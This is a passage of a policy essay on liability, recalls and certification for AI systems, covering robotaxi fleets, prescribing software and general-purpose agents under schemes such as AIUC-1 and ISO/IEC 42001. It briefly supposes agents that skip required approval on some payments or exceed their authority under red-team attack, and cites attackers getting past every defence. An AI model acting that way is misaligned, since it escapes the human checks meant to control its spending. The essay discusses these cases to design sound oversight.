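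In Colorado, a non-profit could offer such a tool with little fear of the regulator, provided it met the policy's conditions. Under the March version of New York's bill, any tenant harmed by the tool's advice, including any of the six, could sue the non-profit. Those six deserve a remedy, but if the risk of paying for it leads the non-profit to shut down the tool, the other 51 will again have to deal with the landlord without help.

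## Updates, withdrawal and liability after an error

A tenant who loses a home because of a tool's wrong answer deserves compensation, and somebody also has to stop the tool from giving other tenants the same answer. When a person makes the mistake, different institutions do these jobs. After a driver kills someone, prosecutors may bring charges, the DMV may suspend the licence, and the victim's family may sue. A doctor who harms a patient may face a malpractice suit, a complaint to the state board and the loss of hospital privileges, though boards rarely take serious action. When an AI system makes the mistake, its company faces both the lawsuit and the regulator. Unlike a driver or doctor, the company can also change how every copy of the system behaves overnight.

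### When an update needs a new approval

People change too, but usually slowly and one at a time, as when a driver's eyesight fades or a doctor's knowledge goes out of date. A developer can replace the pedestrian-recognition software in a whole fleet while the permit stays the same.

The California DMV requires a modified permit for seven kinds of change, all of which concern the permit's limits, such as the type of road, the vehicle model or the top speed. An update that only changes how the cars drive within those limits doesn't require one, and the permit has no expiry date. A company could therefore replace most of its driving software over a few years without a new application, and the approval would then rest on evidence about the old software.

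Reviewing every update would cause a different problem by delaying fixes for dangerous faults. In October 2021, a Pony.AI test car hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving software shutting down. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that the software could mistake a tiny rounding error for evidence that the car was in the wrong place. Pony.AI corrected the code immediately, and NHTSA accepted the repair. Keeping a fleet on the old code while officials studied the new version would not have made anyone safer.

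Suppose a fault injures two people a month and reviewing the fix takes three months. Six people would be injured during the review. Suppose also that the fix has a 5 per cent chance of containing a new fault, which would injure 20 people a month for two months before engineers found it. Releasing the fix without review would then cause two injuries on average (0.05 × 20 × 2), so even a review that caught every new fault would do more harm than good. But if the update only made parking smoother, delaying it would injure nobody and the review would be worthwhile.

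A company can also release a fix that doesn't work. Waymo's robotaxis drove past school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing, and the company issued a software recall in December 2025. It said the corrected software had reached every car by 17 November. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the incidents known to NHTSA happened after that date. In November 2026 the agency opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked.

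Regulators should let companies release urgent fixes immediately, but require them to rerun a standard set of tests on each new version and report the results. The tests should include the situation the fix was meant to handle. A full reassessment makes sense when an update widens what the system may do or replaces the model that makes its decisions, because the old evidence may no longer apply.

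The FDA already lets makers of medical devices get some updates approved in advance. A maker can include a plan in its application that describes the updates it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release those updates without applying again. This works well for a tool that reads one kind of scan. It is harder for a product built on another company's general model, because the supplier may retire that model and force the maker to switch to one the plan didn't cover.

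### Stopping one driver or a whole fleet

On 11 November 2026, the DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred the company from driving its autonomous cars on California's freeways. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, three of the cars had recently entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another had appeared to try to get around a highway patrol car holding back traffic.

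Waymo had supposedly dealt with this problem already. It recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June after some had driven into freeway construction zones, as CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported. Federal records listed 13 such incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Roads and Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*

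The November order applied only to California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the second halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Days later, Waymo filed two more recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that didn't stay stopped when police officers directed traffic by hand.

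A recall of this kind is a software update, so the cars don't have to go to a garage, but the company needs a working update first. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* describes a report that Waymo had already sent out the update for hand signals but was still working on the one for closed lanes.

If a person drives into a closed lane, the police can stop only that driver, but the DMV had reason to stop every Waymo because they all share the fault. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem, but that is weak evidence of safety. Even if one such incident in ten injured a construction worker, there would be a 73 per cent chance of three incidents in a row without an injury.

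Taking the whole fleet off city streets would have been much harder to justify. Waymo's fleet drives about 17 million miles a month. By the company's own figures, average human drivers would have about 50 more injury crashes than Waymo's cars over that distance. With the lower human crash rate from the insurers' study, the difference is about 14. Both figures leave out freeways, so we can't tell from them whether the pause made anyone safer.

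New rules allowed the DMV to act this selectively. Until April 2026 it could only suspend or revoke a permit, according to the California State Assembly. When Cruise's robotaxis blocked emergency crews in August 2023, officials had to persuade the company to halve its fleet voluntarily. Now the DMV can reduce a fleet, exclude certain roads or weather, or require a person in the car. It normally must give 30 days' notice before suspending or revoking a permit, but it can impose restrictions immediately when it finds an imminent hazard. Waymo can get the freeway restriction lifted by showing that it has fixed the problem. Given the school bus recall, the DMV should ask for tests in many different road closures, since releasing an update doesn't show that it works.

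### Finding out about faults

A regulator can't act on a fault it doesn't know about, and companies see most faults first. The DMV used to learn about stalled robotaxis from social media and news reports. Under the new rules, companies must report each time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to move it. The report must include how long the car was there, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of the company's cars were stuck at once. The last detail would help officials recognise another failure like the one during San Francisco's blackout.

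Police officers in California can send a "notice of noncompliance" to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company has 72 hours to forward it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer believed the car's driving could injure someone. Unlike a ticket on one driver's record, these notices can reveal a problem with a whole fleet.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act provides for independent investigations as well as a regulator that monitors vehicles in use, according to the Department for Transport's June 2026 consultation. The investigators' job is to learn from incidents, not to assign blame, much as in air crash investigations. People may speak more openly to an investigator who isn't deciding whether to punish them, and the lesson from one crash can apply to every vehicle with the same software.

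The UN rules leave more of the monitoring to manufacturers, who must report on how well the automated driving performs. Human drivers have no comparable duty. Relying on manufacturers makes sense because they have the data, but they also have a reason to describe a fault as minor, so the authority should be able to check the underlying records, especially after a crash.

### Careless conduct or a defective product

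An injured person who sues a human driver usually has to prove negligence. The classic English definition, which *Mind the Gaps* (2025) quotes from an 1856 case, is doing something a prudent and reasonable person would not do, or failing to do something such a person would. Rane (2024) points out in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* that the reasonable person isn't the average person, who may occasionally text while driving.

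In a product liability claim, the injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but ordinarily doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. In many American states, proving a defective design means showing that the manufacturer could have used a reasonable alternative.

The difference matters in a crash. Imagine that a driverless taxi is travelling at 30 miles an hour when a pedestrian steps into the road 35 metres ahead. The distance it needs to stop is

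vt + v² ÷ 2a

Here v is its speed (13.4 metres per second), t is the time before it starts to brake, and a is how hard it brakes (7 metres per second squared). The reaction times in the table are invented.

| Driver | Time before braking | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Careful person | 1.5 seconds | 33 metres |
| The taxi's software | 2.5 seconds | 46 metres |
| A rival company's software | 0.5 seconds | 20 metres |

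The careful person would have stopped in time, but the taxi hits the pedestrian at about 28 miles an hour. If a court could judge the software as it judges a driver, the recorded reaction time might be enough for the pedestrian to win. In a product liability case, the pedestrian's lawyers might have to pay engineers to find out why the software reacted so late and describe a better design.

Courts have sometimes made it easier to prove fault. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, which lets a court infer fault from the circumstances of an accident, proved useful in lawsuits over Toyota cars that suddenly accelerated.

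Now suppose the pedestrian steps out only 25 metres ahead and the taxi reacts as quickly as the careful person. Neither could stop in time, so the taxi hasn't driven negligently. But the rival's software would have stopped, and the pedestrian's lawyers could argue that the taxi's design was defective because it didn't react as fast. Product liability can therefore require better-than-human driving, although a design defect may be harder to prove than negligence.

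Under either rule, compensation can depend on what the pedestrian did. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2019) describes comparative negligence, which divides the loss according to how much each side contributed to the crash. If the pedestrian lost $500,000 and was 40 per cent to blame for looking at a phone, the company would pay $300,000.

After some prescribing errors, though, a patient could have a stronger case in negligence than in product liability. Suppose an AI service renews a heart medicine that becomes dangerous when a patient's kidneys are failing. The service has correctly asked for a recent blood test in 100,000 cases, but for no obvious reason it skips the question for one patient, who ends up in hospital. A doctor who forgot the test would probably be negligent, whatever their record with other patients. If the court judged the software's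 conduct in the same way, the patient would have a strong case. In a product liability case, the company could reply that no better design was available and that a single unexplained error doesn't prove a defect. The patient would have a much easier product liability case if the company had never programmed the service to ask about blood tests, because adding the question would have cost almost nothing.

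### Judging software as a driver or an agent

In *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen propose that American law recognize a legal fiction called the "Computer Driver". A court could find it negligent whenever it drove less carefully than an attentive, unimpaired person would have in similar circumstances, and the manufacturer would pay. In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), they argue that this category would also keep decisions about liability with the states, which might otherwise lose them to the federal government when equipment replaces a driver.

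A good average record would not be a defence to negligence. Koopman and Widen treat avoiding negligent driving as a separate requirement from being safer than people overall. Courts treat people the same way. A surgeon who has saved hundreds of patients is still liable for carelessly injuring the next one. This approach also fits Abbott's principle that the law should treat human and AI behaviour alike.

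The proposal is attractive because victims wouldn't have to understand the software. Its main weakness shows in the second crash, where the taxi drives as well as a careful person but much worse than the best available system. A company would gain nothing in court from improving beyond the human level. *Law Proofing the Future* describes a compromise by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, who would compare an AI system's performance with that of both people and other algorithms. That could make the taxi company liable for the second crash, though a court would have to decide how soon every company must match the best system.

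Responsibility is harder to assign when control passes between software and a person. In the Pony.AI crash, someone in the driving seat would have had only 2.5 seconds to take over. In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, Widen and Koopman propose rules for when responsibility moves from the computer to the human, and limits on when a court could blame the human for a crash. Without such limits, a manufacturer could avoid liability by handing back control just before impact.

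Another comparison is agency law, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf and under that person's control. Under it, employers usually have to pay for harm that employees negligently cause at work. Kolt (2025) uses agency law in *Governing AI Agents* to analyse AI systems that carry out tasks for a user. If someone tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million through online sales, it isn't obvious which methods the user has authorised or when the agent should ask permission.

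The comparison with a human agent works best when a company uses AI to deal with its customers. Rane cites a Canadian tribunal that held an airline liable for false information from its chatbot, much as it might have been for an employee's mistake. The comparison works less well for a patient who uses a prescribing app, because the app acts for the patient, who can't control how it works and shouldn't have to pay for its errors. An injured person can also sue a human agent directly, but software has no money to pay damages.

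In medicine, several parties may share control. The AMA's liability brief, published on 29 October 2026, would divide responsibility among them according to their authority, access to information and ability to prevent harm. In Nonalgorithmic's summary, developers are responsible for what they design, health systems for where and how they use it, and physicians for the clinical judgement they can meaningfully exercise.

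In the prescribing case, the developer would be responsible if its software failed to ask for the blood test. The clinic would be responsible if it had the test result but never connected its records to the software. A physician who approved the renewal would share responsibility if the result was on the screen, but not if the screen showed only the name of the medicine and an "approve" button. The AMA represents physicians, who benefit from this division, but it is fair because a company shouldn't be able to avoid liability by adding a human who has no real chance to catch its mistakes.

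### Europe's new product rules

The European Union updated its 1985 product liability rules in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. Member states must put the new directive into national law by 9 December 2026. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will then be liable for harm to people even if it wasn't at fault, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains.

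The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but a court can presume either when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. That would help the patient whose blood test the software skipped. The directive also covers defects introduced by a later update and harm caused by a manufacturer failing to supply a necessary safety update. So a company has a financial reason to test its updates even if no regulator reviews them.

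The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a European who lost a court case because a chatbot got a deadline wrong would have to rely on other laws. ActuIA contrasts the directive with JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear any losses from its AI agent. A second directive would have made it easier to sue over AI when someone was at fault, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members were divided in October over whether to bring back AI liability rules.

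### Software that nobody can punish

Liability is supposed to prevent harm as well as pay for it. A driver may slow down for fear of a crash, prison or disgrace, and a surgeon may double-check for fear of losing a career. Software has no career to lose, so some people conclude that regulators can't deter AI afterwards and must check it more strictly at the start. Kolt makes the related argument that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may be less effective for AI agents that act very fast and make decisions people can't interpret.

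Companies can be deterred because investors and executives care about fines, lawsuits and lost permits, and they can order engineers to make the software safer. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine over a false report to federal investigators about a pedestrian its robotaxi had dragged, but losing its permits did the company far more damage.

Companies can usually pay more than individuals. California requires an autonomous vehicle company to show that it could pay $5 million in damages, while an ordinary driver needs only $30,000 of insurance for injuries to one person. Insurers can charge a company more if its cars crash often, or refuse to cover it. Insurers will find it harder to price coverage for a new system with few past claims, or for a failure that could affect a whole fleet on one day.

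Fear also deters people less reliably than the argument requires. Drivers text at the wheel even though it could kill them, and many doctors with repeated malpractice payments have never faced a licensing board. A company with good records of its own errors may respond more consistently to the consequences of causing harm than a tired driver does.

Liability deters carelessness only if the company expects to pay. Many patients never learn that an error harmed them, and some who do can't prove it. A small company may go bankrupt before paying everyone it has injured. In these cases there is a good argument for stricter entry checks, but the reason is weak liability, not the software's inability to feel shame.

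### What caps and shields change

Some proposals would deliberately weaken liability. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023), a review of research on self-driving cars, suggests that policymakers could consider limiting the damages victims can claim, so that fear of lawsuits doesn't keep manufacturers out of the market. It also cites an argument for limiting liability for companies that take reasonable measures to control risk. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (Kingston, 2018) describes a related argument for treating self-driving crashes as negligence, because American settlements over product design are typically almost ten times higher than those over human negligence.

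The concern is reasonable because an AI company pays for the harm its system causes, but nobody pays it for the harm the system prevents. If the company's records also make errors easier to prove, it could pay more than doctors do even though its system makes fewer mistakes. A cap on liability would reduce that disadvantage at the victims' expense, and it could make dangerous faults cheaper to ignore.

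Suppose a fault will seriously injure ten people unless the company spends $12 million to fix it. Each victim would lose $2 million, made up of $800,000 in medical bills and lost earnings and $1.2 million for pain and other non-economic harm. The table assumes a cap of $250,000 on the non-economic part.

| What happens after the injuries | Company pays | Is the fix cheaper? |
|---|---|---|
| All ten recover their full losses | $20 million | Yes |
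| All ten recover, with the cap | $10.5 million | No |
| Five recover their full losses | $10 million | No |
| Five recover, with the cap | $5.25 million | No |

Under the cap, a company that cared only about money would not fix the fault, even though the fix costs much less than the injuries. A regulator could change that with a fine of more than $1.5 million if all ten victims recovered damages, or more than $6.75 million if only five did, provided the company expected officials to discover the fault. The cap would also hurt some victims more than others. A retired person with no earnings to lose may have little to claim for except pain.

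The Cicero Institute's model bill includes a cap of this kind for companies in its trial programme, according to Nonalgorithmic. Many American states already cap such damages for human doctors, so the bill wouldn't necessarily give AI companies special treatment. But it also protects each company's medical director, a physician, from "per-se professional liability" for what the AI does. Nonalgorithmic objects that the bill's licence binds a company and shields the only physician involved, whereas a medical licence binds a person who can be disciplined and asked to explain a choice.

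That physician shouldn't pay for every error in software that someone else designed. But a medical director who ignores reports of dangerous prescriptions should be liable for doing so, and the bill should state this clearly. A legislature that caps what patients can claim should also ask for more evidence before the software treats anyone. The Cicero bill does the reverse by combining a cap with automatic provisional licences.

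If strict entry checks are meant to make up for weak liability, present law applies them in the wrong places. After a robotaxi crash, there is usually an injured person who knows what happened, a detailed recording and a company that can pay. Someone who gets bad legal advice from a chatbot may not know what went wrong, and may have no detailed record of it and no company that can pay, yet legal chatbots need no approval.

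## Certificates for general-purpose agents and who issues them

A regulator can compare medical and legal AI systems with the human professionals who do the same work. A general-purpose AI agent is harder to match to a profession. It is a model connected to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment system, so it can take actions as well as answer questions. The same agent might book a flight, fix a program and pay a supplier in one morning. No human licence covers that mix of work, and people need no licence for most of it.

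The harm an agent can do depends on its tools and permissions. An agent with read-only access to a calendar can at worst misread a date, while one with the password to a company's bank account can lose the company's money. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is a startup that certifies agents and arranges insurance for them. Its *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, argues that an assessor has to examine the whole system as the customer has set it up, including its instructions, memory, tools, credentials, spending limits and the points at which a person must approve something. Ten tools that a customer can switch on or off allow 1,024 combinations, so a certificate means little unless it specifies which one the assessor tested.

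### How much an agent may do alone

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose certifying how much an agent may do without its user. They define five levels by the user's role and illustrate them with a request for research on the economic effects of generative AI.

| Level | User's role | How the research gets done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent helps when asked |
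| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads but asks for the user's views along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only for a password, a sign-off or help with a problem it can't solve |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only watch or switch it off |

The developer chooses an agent's level of autonomy, which doesn't depend on how capable the agent is. A very capable agent can work at level 1 if it has to wait for instructions, and a simple agent whose only tool is a calculator could run unsupervised.

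An autonomy certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", modelled on the safety case, with evidence that the agent stays within that level. A government agency, a non-profit or a company would then run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. If the developer added a tool or moved the agent to a new environment, it would have to renew the certificate, though a minor change might need only a quick review. The proposal leaves open who would pay for certification.

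To find an agent's level, Feng and colleagues would first give it a set of tasks with no help. If it reached the required score, it would count as level 5. If it didn't, the testers would repeat the tasks with a user who only approved or rejected actions, then with one who also gave advice, and so on until the agent reached the score.

This procedure measures how little help an agent needs to succeed, not how much it will do without asking permission. An agent that fails alone because it is bad at the work would get a lower level, and so would a capable agent that stops to wait for permission. An agent could also ask permission for 99 payments and make the hundredth without asking, so testers should count such lapses directly. By the rule of three, 300 payments without a lapse would show that the agent probably skips approval for at most 1% of payments. That rate may be acceptable for an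 agent that orders stationery, but not for one that runs a payroll.

### Stricter permission for actions that can't be undone

A single autonomy level also doesn't distinguish minor mistakes from serious ones. Employers already handle this problem by letting a junior employee order supplies but requiring a manager's signature for a large payment. They could give an agent similar limits, letting it take reversible steps freely but requiring approval for the rest. For actions with serious consequences, AIUC recommends spending limits, human approval or approval by two people, depending on the risk.

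Asking for approval is worthwhile when

p × c × L > k

Here p is the chance that the agent's action is wrong, c is the share of wrong actions that the approver catches, L is the loss from a wrong action after any refund or correction, and k is the cost of the approver's time. As an invented example, suppose the agent is wrong once in 100 actions, an attentive approver catches 80 per cent of the wrong actions, and each check takes a dollar's worth of time.

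| Action | Loss if wrong | Average saving from asking |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel booking with free cancellation | $5 | $0.04 |
| Non-refundable flight | $600 | $4.80 |
| Payment to a new supplier | $20,000 | $160 |

The flight is worth checking, but the hotel booking isn't. The payment justifies a second approver, who would catch 80 per cent of the mistakes the first one missed and save another $32 on average.

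People who have to approve everything soon become inattentive, as Feng and colleagues also warn. If constant requests leave the approver catching only 10 per cent of mistakes, checking the flight saves just 60 cents, which is less than the approver's time is worth. An agent that asks less often about trivial things may therefore be safer when it asks about important ones.

A certificate could also give an agent access to websites that would otherwise block it. Suppose a user tells an agent to shop through the user's own account, and the website blocks it for being automated. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses an economic model to examine who should decide whether the agent gets access. If the website decides, it can protect its systems, but it can also shut out agents that threaten its business, which discourages people from developing them. If the user decides, the developer may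 spend too little on preventing harm to everyone else. As a compromise, Zhang and Xu propose guaranteeing access to certified agents that keep records, respect limits on traffic, collect only the data they need and stop when the user withdraws permission, while letting the website block other agents.

The compromise can do better than either alternative in the simulations, which use illustrative values instead of data from real disputes. Such a certificate would work much like a licence, because an agent without one could lawfully be kept out.

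### How AIUC-1 works

Companies can already buy a certificate called AIUC-1, which AIUC launched in 2025. According to Fortune (2025), AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist compared it to SOC 2, a security report that helps startups win the trust of large customers.

The July 2026 version has 51 current requirements, covering privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Some are met with documents, such as a plan for responding to a security breach, and others with technical safeguards, such as limits on the data an agent can read. Outside experts must test the agent at least every three months for failures such as harmful answers, invented facts and misuse of its tools.

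AIUC says that auditors it has accredited assess the safeguards, while AIUC runs the recurring technical tests and issues the certificate after reviewing the results. The first assessment typically takes four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. The founders said in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the certificate lasts a year and that the company developing the agent pays for it. The price ranges from five to six figures, depending mainly on the product's size.

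AIUC's filing illustrates the process with an agent that might give a customer an unauthorised refund. The company seeking the certificate first has to show that the agent can use only approved tools and has a transaction limit, and that the system logs each action. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. The final report describes what went wrong, what the company fixed and what risks remain. The bank or other business that wants to use the agent decides whether those risks are acceptable.

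AIUC-1's requirements to flag risky outputs for human review and to let users intervene in real time are optional. Human approval before a sensitive action is a supplementary safeguard. A certified agent may therefore be able to move money without anyone approving the payment, so a buyer has reason to read the report as well as the certificate.

The tests include more than 5,000 hostile scenarios, according to *AIUC-1 Explained*, a guide by the security company Mindgard. Passing them is useful evidence, but real attackers can keep changing their approach until something works. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, cited a study in which human attackers got past every defence. Kvist replied that AIUC adds new kinds of attack each quarter, and that how much testing is enough depends on judgement and what customers will pay for. An agent that makes 1,000 payments a day would make about 90,000 between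 quarterly tests.

### Selling the certificate and the insurance

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser considers this combination of roles the most consequential issue with the scheme. Zeltser sees the closest precedent in the credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The developer chooses the auditor, so an auditor known to be strict could lose business. The developer also decides which agent and tools the audit covers.

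According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC also helps clients find and close gaps in their safeguards before certification. That can make the agent safer, but it means AIUC partly judges the results of its own advice.

Kvist answers that rating agencies lost no money directly when their ratings proved wrong, whereas AIUC would. Established insurers provide the cover, and AIUC's pay depends on the profit they make from it. Large claims would reduce that pay and might lead the insurers to stop working with AIUC. The founders' favourite precedent is the UL mark on electrical goods, which began with a testing laboratory that insurers funded. AIUC disclosed its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and asked the board not to prescribe any particular framework. Labenz, who put the rating-agency comparison to the founders, told listeners that he had invested in AIUC.

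Whether the insurance outweighs the fees depends on the amounts. AIUC gains financially from refusing to certify a weak agent when

s × i × L > F

F is the fee AIUC gives up by refusing to certify the agent, L is the extra insured loss it expects if it certifies, i is the chance that the developer buys the insurance, and s is the share of the loss that comes out of AIUC's pay. Suppose the fee is $50,000 and the expected loss is $200,000. If half of such developers buy insurance, AIUC is better off financially refusing only if it bears more than half of the loss. If all of them do, it must bear more than a quarter. Buyers would need to know AIUC's share to judge how strong Kvist's answer is.

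The formula leaves out AIUC's reputation, which gives it another reason to be strict. It also leaves out harm to people who never file a claim, and that harm gives AIUC no financial reason to refuse anyone a certificate. AIUC also collects fees every year, while a rare disaster may not happen for a decade.

Insurance can't yet provide much of an independent check on the tests, either. Insurers have few past claims from AI agents, so AIUC offers them its test results as a substitute. Reinsurance News reports that safer agents get better terms. But if the tests miss a fault, premiums won't reflect it, at least until claims arrive. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a national database of AI incidents to supply the missing data. AIUC could help by publishing how many agents fail its tests and how many certified agents later lead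 to claims.

### A well-run company or a safe agent

A company can also get a certificate for the way it manages AI. The international standard for this, ISO/IEC 42001, covers such things as who is responsible for AI and how the company assesses the risks of AI. An auditor can confirm all of this without testing what any particular agent does. The certificate therefore doesn't establish that an agent is competent, just as a hospital's good procedure for appointing surgeons doesn't establish that a particular surgeon can operate.

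The roles are more separate than in AIUC-1. An international body wrote the standard, a certification body audits the company and decides whether to grant, suspend or withdraw the certificate, and an accreditor checks the certification body. *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), from the Indian accreditor NABCB, requires the certification body to keep authority over those certificate decisions. A second standard, summarised in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), adds rules on auditors' competence, impartiality and conflicts of interest. Certification bodies may not advise a client on building the management system they will certify.

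The client still chooses and pays the certification body, so the accreditor has to be willing to discipline lenient bodies. The American accreditor ANAB publishes a list of suspensions, but several recent ones were voluntary, so the list is weak evidence of how strict ANAB is.

The two kinds of certificate can complement each other. BSI, the British standards company, offers audits for AIUC-1 alongside its work on ISO/IEC 42001, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Zeltser advises buyers to look for both. For buyers who can have only one, a test of the agent itself is better evidence of how it will handle its next payment, while good management matters more for next year's version.

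### Europe's rules and America's standards

The European Union's AI Act has no separate category for agents. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), the legal duties that apply to an agent depend on its field, what it does there and whose rights it affects. The main duty for an agent that answers customers' questions is to tell them that it is an AI. An agent that screens job applications is "high-risk", even if it runs on the same model. The company behind a general-purpose agent therefore has to decide in advance which uses to allow.

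Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider has to show through a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, human oversight, accuracy and security. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, the provider carries out this assessment itself. An outside body must be involved for some biometric systems, and for products such as many medical devices whose own rules already require one. National authorities can order an unsafe system off the market. But a recruitment agent can reach the market without anyone outside the company having tested it, which is less independent scrutiny than AIUC-1 involves.

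These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the Parliament and the member states backed new dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover. One reason for proposing a delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. In April 2026, most were still working drafts, which the standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of the year. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently satisfy the Act.

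The US National Institute of Standards and Technology began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It supports industry standards, shared protocols and research into agents' security and identity, but it doesn't certify anything. The identity research could help certifiers, because a bank or website can't check an agent's certificate until it knows which agent it is dealing with and whom that agent represents.

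### Private verifiers with a public licence

Several American legislatures want government to decide what outcomes AI systems should achieve and private bodies to check whether they do. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, the non-profit that leads the campaign for this model, describes a system in which government licenses independent verification organisations that compete to do the checking, and AI companies choose whether to take part.

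The outcomes could include child safety, privacy and keeping a system under human control, according to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers*. A company that passed would get a "rebuttable presumption" that it had met a heightened standard of care. If someone sued, the court would assume the company had met that standard unless the injured person proved otherwise.

California adopted two laws of this kind on 9 September 2026. Senate Bill 813 sets out how verification organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, according to CIO Dive. Assembly Bill 1405, Chapter 178 of the 2026 statutes (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026), creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. A 2025 analysis by the California Assembly shows that AB 1405, as it then stood, covered only audits required by other state laws and would not itself have required anyone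 to hire an auditor.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* compares the different versions other legislatures have chosen. Connecticut is starting a multiyear pilot in which its consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would go further by requiring the largest AI developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would audit the developers' risk management and report to federal overseers.

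Fathom points out that the developer, the tester and the body that sets the standard would all be separate, which is an improvement on AIUC-1. But AI Frontiers objects that under these plans the developer would typically choose and pay its verifier. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act by noting that public companies don't decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit. But they do choose and pay their auditors, and Enron's auditor approved its accounts while earning large consulting fees from the company. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many AI assessors are small organisations that could come to depend on the companies they test, which may leave them even more exposed to this conflict of interest.

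Those who promote independent checks also have financial ties to one another. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, founded a non-profit institute that calls for audits of the most advanced models, and its funders include Fathom and AIUC, according to Fortune (2026). Their arguments may be right, but a legislator shouldn't treat the three groups' opinions as independent.

AI Frontiers would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that whoever assessed the risk would also have money at stake. This is a stronger version of Kvist's argument, since the insurer bears the loss directly and developers couldn't opt out. But it has the same gap, because insurers pay only for harm that somebody can prove.

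A simpler remedy would be to follow the model of driving tests, where learners pay for the test but don't choose the examiner. A state could charge developers a fee, pay verifiers from a common fund and assign one to each developer. This would remove some of the competition that Fathom values, but verifiers could still compete for the state's approval, and none could attract customers by being lenient.

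### Catastrophic risk and everyday competence

A clean audit of a frontier developer, a company that builds the most advanced models, shows little about whether its agent can do a job such as booking flights for the right dates. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have independent audits every year from 2028, but these concern how a company manages catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon.

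A Fathom author draws a similar distinction in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. The author argues that state laws make developers publish a safety framework, whereas independent verification would be a "crash test of the products themselves". The FRONTIER Act's audits of risk management seem closer to the published framework than to the crash test.

| Scheme | Who pays | What the assessor checks | Who can withdraw approval |
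|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy certificate (proposal) | Not settled | How much the agent does without its user | Not settled, but changes to the agent can invalidate it |
| AIUC-1 | The developer | Safeguards, and behaviour under attack | AIUC, as the issuer |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company | How the company manages AI | The certification body |
| EU conformity assessment | The provider | Legal requirements for high-risk systems | National authorities can remove the system from sale |
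| State-approved verifiers | Usually the developer | Outcomes or legal duties set by the state | The verifier, under state oversight |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The developer | Risk management | Federal overseers, who would license the verifiers |
| Illinois audits | The developer | Management of catastrophic risk | Nobody, since the audit grants no approval |

### A human benchmark for each job

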